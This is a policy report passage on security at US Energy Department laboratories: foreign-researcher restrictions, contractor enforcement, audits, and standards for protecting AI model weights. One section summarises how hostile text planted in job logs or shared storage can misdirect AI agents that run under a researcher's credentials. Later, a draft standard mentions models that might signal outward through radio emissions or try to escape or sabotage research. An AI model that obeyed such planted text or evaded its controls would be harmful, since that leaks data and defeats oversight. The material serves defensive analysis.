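The best recent example of the drawbacks of restrictions comes from NIST rather than a DOE laboratory. In February 2026, a NIST director confirmed that foreign researchers could stay for only three years, including time they had already spent there. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that researchers were looking for new jobs and even new countries, and that the secrecy of the decision upset physicists. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the limits went beyond what was "reasonable and appropriate to protect research security", according to *Major government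 research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists*.

The NIST reports show disruption but give no figure for the research lost, and the senators' letter gives none for the secrets lost. In June 2024, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a ban at all DOE laboratories. Its bill described international cooperation as critical but found that foreign powers were targeting the laboratories (Ambrose, 2024).

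The White House has also taken opposing positions on global talent. Its 2025 National Security Strategy said that such talent "undercuts American workers". A new science strategy in August 2026 promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter for national security, according to Graham's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

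### Judging people by nationality

The best argument for considering nationality is that an honest person can still come under pressure. Cotton and Lee point to China's National Intelligence Law, which they say obliges every citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand. A government can also threaten relatives at home. A background check would not reveal pressure that has yet to begin, and American agencies cannot easily look at records in China.

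Nationality is a very crude guide to who will do harm. If 20 of the 2,100 Chinese nationals who worked for DOE's laboratories were passing on secrets, dismissing all 2,100 would stop those 20 but also remove 2,080 people who had done nothing wrong. Some of the 2,080 would probably take their skills to a competitor, perhaps China.

Place of birth is an even weaker guide. Someone who left Shanghai as a baby faces the same questionnaire as someone who arrived last month from a Chinese university. Order 142.3C does not apply to American citizens, although its definition of a foreign talent programme includes schemes that recruit people "regardless of citizenship". A separate Department of Energy order on such schemes, *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020), covers what people do and who pays them.

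Rules about nationality also do not stop hackers who never apply for access. The intruders who broke into European supercomputers in 2020 used the accounts of researchers the centres had already approved.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that private AI companies should vet individuals according to risk so they can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. The same approach seems right for open supercomputers. An applicant's current employer, funding and project are better indicators of risk than birthplace, and if doubts remain, a laboratory can limit what the applicant's account can access. The ban at the weapons laboratories is easier to defend, because few of the people it excludes could have obtained a clearance anyway and a single mistake there could be far more serious.

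### AI agents with a user's credentials

All of these checks assume that the user is a person. In December 2026, Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, said the department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network, according to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026). Gil leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he envisages an "Internet of Science".

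An AI agent can take over much of the tedious work around a supercomputer, such as reading the log of a failed job, repairing the script and resubmitting the job. In one project, a group of agents built and repaired more than 200 scientific software packages. An agent usually works through its user's account, with access to all the files and computing time available to that user. It has no nationality or employment history to check, and Order 142.3C contains no separate rules for agents.

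*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the risk of a "hijacked authorized agent". Language models can mistake text they are reading for instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. An attacker who can influence a log, a shared file or the description of a software tool could use this weakness to misdirect an agent that reads it, without needing a password, root access or any change to the model's weights.

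Li gives the example of a researcher who belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job in one of them failed. Hostile text in the job's log leads the agent to read files from the other project or start an unrelated job. The researcher has permission to do both, so the operating system and the scheduler record nothing unusual.

An attacker could plant text meant to misdirect AI agents in a supercomputer's shared storage, where it can remain for weeks until an agent reads it. Logs can also contain such text, and an agent can't simply ignore them because it needs their evidence to repair a job. Agents exchange messages and files, so a misdirected agent could mislead another with different access. The harm could include leaked data, wasted computing time or unnoticed changes to a scientific result.

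Li's paper analyzes the threat but does not measure how often such attacks succeed. Researchers have measured this for agents that handle email, banking and travel, but their tests don't include schedulers or shared scientific storage. Li is developing a benchmark called TaskBound to fill this gap. Until TaskBound or a similar test produces results, nobody can say how likely an agent at Oak Ridge is to be fooled by a poisoned log.

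### Why checking identity is not enough

Multi-factor login confirms that the right person started the session, but it doesn't stop a hijacked AI agent from acting within that session. File permissions limit which files the account may open, but they don't restrict access to what the current task requires. Separating users from one another doesn't help when an agent misuses its own user's access.

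Monitoring has similar limits. Many agents send text to a model on an outside company's servers. If an agent included confidential data in a request, it would look like ordinary encrypted traffic to an approved service. Even a full record of the agent's actions might not show whether the user asked for them or a hostile file prompted them.

Stricter vetting would make no difference in Li's example, since the user is honest. A security clearance wouldn't solve the problem either, because a misdirected agent on a classified machine could still pass one team's information to another team not permitted to see it.

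### Limits on what an agent may do

Li proposes giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent repairing a job in one project could read that project's files but not those of the user's other projects. A limit on computing time would also contain any damage the agent does. An agent diagnosing a fault, for example, may need only one node for an hour.

Other proposals deal with the information an agent receives and sends. The software around the agent could label each piece of text by its source and treat a sentence from a log differently from a user's request. The laboratory could control what goes to outside models, check the descriptions of software tools as well as their code, and clear or label old files in shared storage. It could also link the records of agents that work together, because a leak spread across several agents in small steps might look harmless in each agent's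 log.

The hardest part is deciding what a task includes. Repairing a script has fairly clear limits, but a scientist who asks an agent to look for something interesting in the data may not know in advance which files the agent will need. If the limits are too tight, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission, and users may start to approve requests without reading them. Li also leaves open whether the agent's own software, the scheduler, the storage system or a separate monitor should enforce the limits. The agent's own software seems the weakest choice, because an attacker who misdirects the agent may also be able to bypass limits enforced there.

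DOE could have people supervise AI agents much as hosts supervise foreign visitors. Order 142.3C requires each visitor to have a host who understands the work, is responsible for the visitor's conduct and does not have too many visitors to supervise. A scientist who starts 50 agents before going home for the night would not meet that standard. A laboratory could start limiting now how many agents each person supervises, and give each agent a separate account with access to one project and a small allowance of computing time.

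## How are the rules enforced on contractors and partner companies?

A DOE order binds the department's own staff once a senior official approves it. Outside organisations run 16 of the 17 laboratories, and an order binds them only through their contracts. Companies that lend equipment, donate software or use the machines have other kinds of agreement, some of which impose hardly any security duties.

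### From a DOE order to a subcontract

NIST cannot make laboratory contractors follow SP 800-161, its guide to supply chain risk. The Department of Energy therefore attached a contractor requirements document to Order 205.1D. Under this document, contractors must, among other things, ensure that they and their subcontractors have policies on supply chain management, software development and software bills of materials, as described in SP 800-161.

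The document then has to be added to each laboratory's contract. Every M&O contract contains a standard clause, *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives*, which requires the contractor to comply with every order on an attached list, known as List B. To add an order, the contracting officer first notifies the contractor, which has 30 days to explain how the change would affect cost, schedule and technical work. The officer then decides and must announce the decision at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The contractor can negotiate over money and deadlines but cannot veto the change.

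DOE has less power over its other contractors. It can add an order to one of their contracts only if the contractor agrees, according to *DOE Directives*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. A cloud company partway through a five-year contract could therefore decline a new security order until the contract came up for renewal.

The last step is flow-down, in which the laboratory contractor must pass the requirements on to subcontractors "at any tier", including subcontractors' own subcontractors. The contractor has to do this only as far as its own compliance requires, and it initially decides for itself how far that is. It clearly needs to pass the security rules on to a firm that maintains Frontier's login nodes, but not to one that supplies office chairs. It is less clear whether it must pass them on to a small company that writes a monitoring tool for the machine.

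Flow-down has failed before at NNSA. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined how NNSA and its contractors oversaw subcontractors' cybersecurity. An NNSA directive required this oversight, but three of seven contractors did not believe it was their contractual responsibility, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO detects IT-OT cybersecurity loopholes at NNSA*. GAO concluded that NNSA had "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. NNSA may have improved since then, but the example shows that a contractor can sign a requirement without realising that it applies to its subcontractors' computers.

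### Keeping contracts up to date

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, publishes the list of DOE orders in its contract. Some changes take effect soon after DOE approves them. DOE approved its new rules on foreign access on 31 March 2026, and they took effect at Fermilab on 2 April. On 18 August, DOE changed 34 entries on the list, adding 26 new or revised orders and removing eight. It had approved one of the new orders 13 days earlier. Both gaps are shorter than the notice periods in the standard clause, so DOE had presumably consulted the contractor on drafts, or the contractor had agreed to move faster.

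Other changes take years to reach a contract. In July 2026, Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* still listed Order 205.1C as active, more than two years after DOE replaced it with 205.1D. The laboratory warns that the page is not its official record, so the contract may be more current. If the contract still includes 205.1C, that version remains binding, because cancelling an order does not remove it from a contract.

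An order can also be removed from a contract by mistake. A contract change at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado restored the requirements of DOE's technical security order, which had been "errantly removed" from List B.

Once an order is in the contract, the laboratory has to show that it complies. Berkeley Lab published a clause-by-clause account of how it met Order 205.1C. Each year, its chief information officer and DOE's site manager agree on an acceptable level of risk, and the laboratory sends a letter describing the remaining risk. Regular meetings and reports provide further evidence. Of the account's 15 entries, the laboratory checked off nine itself, and the other six do not apply because it has no national security systems.

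DOE calls this approach contractor assurance. The contractor checks its own work, and federal staff check whether its methods are sound. This makes sense for a department with few inspectors and many specialised machines, but it depends on the contractor reporting its weaknesses frankly. Outsiders learn little from Berkeley's account, because much of the evidence is "available on request". They can see that the laboratory has a process for handling incidents but not how well the process works.

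A laboratory contractor does not have to follow every new federal policy immediately. Under Order 205.1D, a new OMB memorandum or NIST guideline must first go through the contracting officer or the laboratory's assurance process. This protects laboratories from sudden and conflicting demands, but it also means a rule can apply to civil servants at DOE headquarters months before it applies to the people who run Frontier.

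### Five kinds of agreement

Laboratories work with companies under several kinds of agreement, and what happens after a security failure depends heavily on which one applies.

| Agreement | Typical use | Where the security duties come from | Main remedies after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating contract | Running a laboratory | DOE orders on List B | Reduce the fee, fine the contractor in some cases, or replace it |
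| Purchase | Buying a supercomputer or cloud service | The terms of the purchase, including any flow-down | Reject the product, withhold payment or claim damages |
| Cooperative research agreement | Joint research with a company | Negotiated terms and the laboratory's site rules | Stop the work and end the agreement |
| User agreement | Running programs on a laboratory's machine | The facility's rules for users | Suspend the account or end the project |
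| Memorandum of understanding | Announcing plans to work together | Usually nothing that a court would enforce | End the cooperation |

Laws against hacking, theft and illegal exports apply regardless of what the parties have signed. Their agreement matters most for ordinary carelessness, such as leaving a flaw unpatched or waiting a month to report a break-in.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory and the company share the work. The company may contribute money, staff or equipment but receives no federal funds, so DOE has no payment to withhold. In a strategic partnership project, the company pays the laboratory to do research for it. New versions of DOE's orders on both arrangements were added to Fermilab's contract in August 2026. The orders bind Fermilab, which must then negotiate suitable terms with each company.

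One company can have several kinds of agreement at once. AMD supplies the Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge, uses some of its computing time and contributes to the Genesis Mission. If AMD delivered processors with compromised firmware, the laboratory would rely on the purchase terms. If an AMD engineer misused an account on Lux, the rules for users would probably apply. If an intruder stole data through AMD's donated software, the laboratory might have no contractual remedy unless the donation had security terms.

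### The Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion in contributions

That gap matters because the Genesis Mission depends heavily on contributions. In October 2026, eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million.

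The arrangement reverses the usual relationship between the government and its suppliers. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, who expects companies to invest first and earn revenue later. In July, Google announced a $40 million contribution of cloud credits and AI tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) for researchers.

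A customer can normally refuse to pay a supplier that breaks its security promises. DOE isn't paying for these credits, so it would have to threaten something else, such as excluding the company from future work. That could be quite effective against a company that hopes to sell to all 17 laboratories, but much less effective against one that had decided to leave the government market.

The announcements describe the size of the contributions but not their security terms. Some companies began with memoranda of understanding, as OpenAI did with DOE in December 2025. A memorandum is a reasonable way to start, because the parties may not yet know which data or machines they will use, but it is a poor basis for giving a company access to unpublished research.

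DOE's existing rules only partly cover donated cloud computing. A cloud system that DOE operates, or that a company operates for DOE, needs an authorisation even if the computing time is free. But Order 205.1D's extra check before anyone completes a cloud "procurement" may not apply to a gift. How the rules apply is even less clear when a university researcher uses donated credits in a company's own cloud, because the researcher's data may be part of a Genesis project without the cloud being a DOE system.

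Many companies will also have funding awards, which give DOE more control. According to Wilkinson, applicants for large team projects had to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the members of the first 278 winning teams. DOE can withhold money from a project that breaks the terms of its award, though the company may be only one of several members and may receive little of the money.

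The executive order that created the mission already calls for uniform cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators. DOE could make them a condition of joining the consortium, whatever other agreements a company signs. The standards would need to cover how soon a company must report a break-in, who can read researchers' prompts and files, and when the company must delete that data. A company that gives away $200 million in services should be able to accept these terms, particularly if it already offers them to commercial customers.

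### Fees, fines and lost contracts

DOE's most routine way to penalize laboratory contractors is to reduce their fees. The Office of Science grades its contractors every year on their science and their management, including security, and poor grades reduce the fee. The amounts are small. A contractor running a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year might earn $8 million, so losing a tenth of its fee would cost it $800,000. The contractor may worry more about the bad grade, which could hurt its chances of winning other federal contracts.

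DOE can also fine contractors, but only for some failures. Under its *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), a contractor that breaks the rules on protecting classified information may face a civil penalty. A site security plan that a federal official has approved has the same force as a DOE order, so a contractor can be liable for breaking its own plan. In 2007, NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California after police found classified documents from Los Alamos at the home of a subcontractor's employee. These fines do not apply to ordinary unclassified research on a machine such as Frontier.

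An authorising official can withdraw a computer's permission to operate with immediate effect. But this harms the scientists who use the computer as much as the contractor that failed to protect it, so officials are likely to prefer conditions and deadlines, except in an emergency.

The most severe penalty for an operator is losing the contract to run its laboratory. After a series of security and management failures at Los Alamos, DOE announced in 2003 that it would open the laboratory's contract to competition for the first time. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, and in 2006 a new company took over, with the university as one of its partners. Most staff usually stay when the operator changes, which protects the research but may also preserve the habits that caused the failures.

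### False claims and the Georgia Tech case

A contractor that lies about its security may be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Billing for work while hiding a failure to meet the contract's security requirements can count as a false claim. An employee who knows about the failure can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered.

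In September 2025, the Justice Department announced that Georgia Tech's research corporation would pay $875,000 to settle a case over cybersecurity on Defense Department contracts. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the case. The government alleged that one of the university's laboratories had worked for years without antivirus software and that the university had reported a misleading security score. The settlement did not determine liability, and the university denied wrongdoing, saying the government had told it that the research did not need cybersecurity restrictions.

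Penn State had agreed to pay $1.25 million in a similar case in 2024, which involved 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The allegations in both cases concerned what the universities had promised and reported, so neither case required proof that an intruder had stolen anything.

The act gives universities and companies a strong reason to report accurately and rewards the people best placed to notice a false report. It may also encourage these organizations to promise as little as possible. It is poorly suited to the Genesis contributions because a company that donates computing credits usually doesn't bill the government.

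### The Defense Department's certification scheme

The Defense Department checks more of its suppliers before awarding them contracts. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers companies that keep sensitive government information on their own computers. The department created the programme in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about its complexity, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At Level 2, a company must meet 110 requirements from NIST's guide for non-government systems. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an approved private assessor.

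DOE has no supplier certificate equivalent to CMMC. A laboratory's own machines go through authorisation, but the security of a supplier's computers depends mainly on what the laboratory puts in the contract and how carefully it checks compliance. A company that works for six laboratories may have to answer six sets of questions. CMMC gives every customer the same evidence before the company receives sensitive files.

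The main difficulty is finding enough good assessors. About 80,000 companies need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. A certificate lasts three years, so if all 80,000 needed an outside assessment, assessors would have to complete more than 500 a week. GAO found that the Defense Department had no plan for a shortage.

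The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2025 that the department had not properly checked whether assessment firms met all the eligibility requirements before approving them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* (2026). A certificate from a poorly vetted assessor could be worse than none, because customers may stop asking about a certified contractor's security.

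DOE would probably gain little from building its own version of CMMC. It could accept suppliers' existing CMMC certificates as evidence and concentrate its own checks on suppliers that can affect a supercomputer directly. It would still need those checks because a certificate for a company's office network doesn't cover the firmware in the servers the company sells.

### What the auditors found at DOE

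The DOE Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the department, reviews the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. For *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), it tested controls at 29 locations in fiscal year 2024. The department had closed only 19 of the 63 recommendations left over from earlier reviews. The office added 79 more, of which the department closed three, leaving 120 open at the end of the year. Three sites asked the auditors not to retest old problems because they hadn't finished fixing them.

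Many of the failures were basic. Nine locations had computers with unsupported software or missing updates. At one of them, the auditors found serious flaws from unsupported software on 58 of the 62 workstations they tested. At another, they found missing updates on 10 of 15 servers one year and on 17 of 18 the next. Elsewhere, two organisations each believed they were not responsible for fixing flaws on certain workstations, so nobody updated them.

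The auditors also found failures in authorisation at some sites. One system was last authorised to operate in 2014, although it needed a new authorisation every three years. Officials started the process in 2017 but did not finish it, partly because they planned to retire the system, which was still running at the time of the audit. Another site had tested only 18% of the controls on a system whose failure could cause severe harm.

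Of six sites that the auditors assessed in more depth, three were at the lowest of five levels for making sure that outside products and services met security requirements, while the other three did this effectively. Three sites also lacked an adequate process for keeping out counterfeit parts. Some blamed their dependence on DOE's central supply chain programme, which two of them were still joining.

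The next year's review was only slightly more encouraging. In *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), the DOE Office of Inspector General reported 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Managers at two locations rejected nine of its 73 recommendations. The office kept those nine open because its tests supported them, but it cannot make the managers comply.

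In a separate audit, the accounting firm KPMG reviewed DOE's overall cybersecurity governance for the department's inspector general, who published a summary in May 2026 (DOE Office of Inspector General, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program*, 2026). KPMG identified eight areas for improvement, including outdated contracts and missing standard terms for main contractors and subcontractors. DOE also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems. DOE accepted all 11 recommendations.

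These problems make enforcement much harder because DOE cannot easily penalise a contractor for ignoring a rule that never reached its contract, or check a system that is missing from its inventory. AI adds another difficulty. In December 2025, the inspector general warned that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, as MeriTalk reported.

### What an audit can show about security

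An audit can establish whether a laboratory did what it promised, but it is a less reliable measure of how hard the laboratory would be to break into.

The number of open recommendations nearly doubled in a year, from 63 to 120. Security may have got worse, but the auditors may also have looked harder or visited weaker sites. The recommendations might also range in severity from a missing signature to a server that a competent intruder could take over. The public reports leave out locations and technical details, for good reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the problems affected a supercomputer.

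The results are difficult to interpret, as the use of outdated standards shows. At four sites, 82 of 101 systems still followed the fourth edition of NIST's catalogue of controls, which NIST had withdrawn in 2021. Some managers said they lacked staff or had given priority to other known weaknesses. A laboratory that fixes its servers before rewriting its security plans may have made the right choice. But the fourth edition lacks the supply chain (SR) family of controls, which NIST added in the fifth, so nobody may have considered some of the risks from suppliers to those systems.

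The inspector general listed no recommendations on supply chains from 2022 to 2024, even though it gave some sites its lowest rating on the subject. A lack of recommendations therefore doesn't prove that security is good.

Audits are more informative when auditors test the machines as well as the documents. DOE's inspector general scanned for vulnerabilities such as unpatched servers, which are weaknesses regardless of a site's policy. Simulated attacks would also show whether staff notice an intruder and how far the intruder gets. DOE could also publish how long its laboratories typically take to fix serious flaws, without revealing where those flaws are. A drop from 40 days to 10, for example, would be better evidence of progress than 20 closed audit recommendations.

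### The February order on counterintelligence

On 23 February 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued Order 475.3 on intelligence and counterintelligence work, replacing a 1992 order on foreign intelligence. Laboratory contractors must support the department's insider threat programme and cooperate with investigations by the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office. The department's intelligence office must agree to a laboratory's choice of senior counterintelligence officer.

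The order affects partner companies because counterintelligence staff must review many of a laboratory's dealings with foreigners, including cooperative research agreements and strategic partnership projects. The reviews cover foreign ownership, so an American start-up with a large foreign investor might wait longer for an agreement than a competitor without one. Disagreements about the risk can go up to an under secretary's office, as can disagreements about foreign researchers.

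GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026) predicts higher costs for contractors, including for background checks on their investors, partners, employees and subcontractors. The contractor requirements do not list such checks, so the article may overestimate the costs, but someone still has to gather the information for the reviews.

The order gives contracting officers confusing instructions. They must ask a laboratory contractor for its views on an "appropriately tailored" set of requirements, but must then put the requirements document into the contract "without alteration". DOE set no deadline for adding the document. DOE requires Order 475.3 in every laboratory management contract, but the order was still missing from Fermilab's published list after the August update.

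### The August changes and the case for lighter rules

In August, DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives, including 34 in the contract of Berkeley Lab (2026). Fermilab's list suggests that the main cybersecurity rules did not change. Order 205.1D has been in Fermilab's contract since the award, and the August update also did not change the orders on information technology, privacy and login credentials.

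Order 470.7, which the Department of Energy (DOE) approved on 5 August, replaced eight security orders. Most of it concerns guards, nuclear material and classified documents, but two of the orders it replaced dealt with information security and controlled unclassified information. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive material that is not secret, such as personal records and export-controlled designs, and some of it is on open supercomputers. DOE used to have a separate order on this material, but the new order has only one sentence about it, which refers contractors to the federal regulation.

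DOE describes the change as a move away from "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods". Each site now writes more of its own rules in a security plan, which a federal official must approve. Contracts are to define the results contractors must achieve.

Supporters of lighter rules argue that scientists and security staff spend too much time on duplicate requirements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) cites more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others to simplify the department's directives. Berkeley Lab says modernising the rules does not weaken DOE's commitment to standards. The audits partly support simplification. Sites that blamed a lack of staff for their outdated security plans might do better with fewer documents to maintain, and a site with no nuclear material has little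 use for rules written to protect such material.

The same audits also provide the best argument against relying more on local plans. Several sites had failed to write adequate procedures even when national rules required them, and others had not updated their plans for years. If each site sets its own rules, auditors will find it harder to compare laboratories, and a company that works with several of them may face different demands at each. A weak local plan could also produce fewer audit findings than a strong one because it sets fewer requirements for the site to meet.

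Local flexibility is easier to justify for physical security than for cybersecurity, because the laboratories' computers are connected to one another and a company's AI tools may reach many laboratories at once. DOE was therefore probably right to leave Order 205.1D in place while it loosened other rules, but it still has to add the order's current version to every contract that needs it.

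## What would it take to keep out the most capable states?

DOE bases its rules for open machines on the harm a breach would cause. A laboratory could follow all of them and still be unable to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting AI models from theft, based on how capable the attacker is. AI companies and security researchers have since built on this scale.

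### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also gives the rough limits on each attacker's resources.

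| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attack | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
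| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

An insider has much less money than a criminal group but already has access, so RAND judged that both take a similar investment to stop. The upper levels also require independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

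RAND's upper levels each include a government standard as one item on a longer list. SL3 includes the NIST requirements behind the Defense Department's CMMC certificates, SL4 includes FedRAMP's high baseline, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND defined an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

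### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top security level possible by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to defend against the strongest attacker RAND describes, which has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It is written mainly with an AI company in mind that is close to automating its own research, and whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

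Like NIST's rules for supercomputers, the draft is an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to let a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Later versions will add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs.

The standard places all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The network can link several sites, including offices, but every link must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the computers that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building.

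Suppose an engineer wants to change how a model trains. They write the program on the wider SL5 network, where people can experiment fairly freely. The program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can enter an enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. If the finished model then designs its own experiments, they run on confined machines outside the enclave.

The rooms must have a continuous barrier across walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could use to work out what the computers are processing. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which cuts signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with the outside.

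The company sorts its staff into five levels of sensitivity. Applicants complete a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks them again every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

For most supplier checks, the standard refers companies back to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. It adds some controls that the moderate baseline lacks, including using a varied set of suppliers and passing requirements down to subcontractors. Companies must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. This adds modest protection against an attacker who might spend years infiltrating a chip factory. A hidden circuit could pass such a test, and the standard leaves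 chip makers to decide how to prevent tampering during manufacturing.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private background checks can be good enough, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. Under their draft, companies must keep outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. The team concedes that current screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. A later version is meant to cover most defences against a model that tries to escape or sabotage research.

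### How long a theft would take

The draft's most distinctive measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Even an intruder who defeats every other defence can only extract the weights slowly.

A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits. Stealing it over a connection limited to 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second would take about 9 days. At 100 kilobits (100,000 bits) a second, it would take about 2.5 years. The slower limit gives staff far longer to notice the theft and makes the model less valuable by the time the thief has all of it. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that trend held, after 2.5 years a rival could train an equally good model with less than a tenth of the original computing.

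However, a thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND warns that models often still work well at 4 bits per weight. If the original used 16 bits, a 4-bit copy would be 250 gigabytes and take under eight months to steal at the slower rate. Many large models consist of separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on its own. Stealing a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take only 58 days. RAND therefore advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

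The draft standard sets no figure for how much data may leave, but RAND suggested limits. At SL4, the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying out the full model would take 20 years. At SL5, the isolated network may release up to 50 gigabytes a month. Although this figure is higher, it includes data that people carry out on disks, several people must approve each release, and the SL4 limit still applies.

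Experts gave RAND very different views on whether such limits are practical. A rate of 100 kilobits a second allows roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a team that asks a model questions but far too slow for scientists who need to move terabytes of simulation data. Small models are also harder to protect this way. Even at 100 kilobits a second, an attacker could steal a specialised 5-gigabyte chemistry model in less than five days.

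A limit on outgoing data would not stop an attacker from poisoning the training data or an employee from walking out with a disk. Nor would it protect a second copy of the weights on a less secure computer. A rival could still collect a model's ordinary answers and use them to train an imitation.

Limits are weakest against the theft of ideas. A company could protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's levels to the techniques that make AI models better, some of which fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They identify 44 ways to steal these techniques, and the experts they consulted worried most about people. The main defence in their paper is to divide knowledge so that few employees understand the whole method. The highest level could also require a ban on remote work, restrictions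 on travel and possibly living quarters on site.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

On an ordinary server, the main processor passes data to the AI accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) and can read that data. An intruder who gains root access to the server may therefore be able to copy the model's weights while it is running. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent this, because the accelerator needs them unencrypted to do its calculations.

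Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from part of its memory before decrypting the weights and running the model. It encrypts the results before it lets the server read that memory again. The owner of the weights can withhold the key until the chip passes attestation.

RAND found overwhelming support for confidential computing among its experts and included it in SL4, although it described the versions for GPUs as immature in 2024. RAND requires that the chip resist physical attacks and that the encryption key never leave the chip's protected area. It also requires that only approved code run there, because an attacker could otherwise run a program that prints out the weights.

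Current chips do not fully meet these conditions, according to Thiergart and colleagues. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on protections in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the model. The security claims for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. Finally, an attacker might combine several permitted operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data.

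The third problem has two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, makes the accelerator check the order of operations and removes the need to trust the main processor. Companies could instead combine operations into larger fixed blocks and verify that these don't leak. It is uncertain whether either method will work for training and for research on a model's inner workings. Chip makers also need years to add security features, so a company that waits until it needs these features will get them too late.

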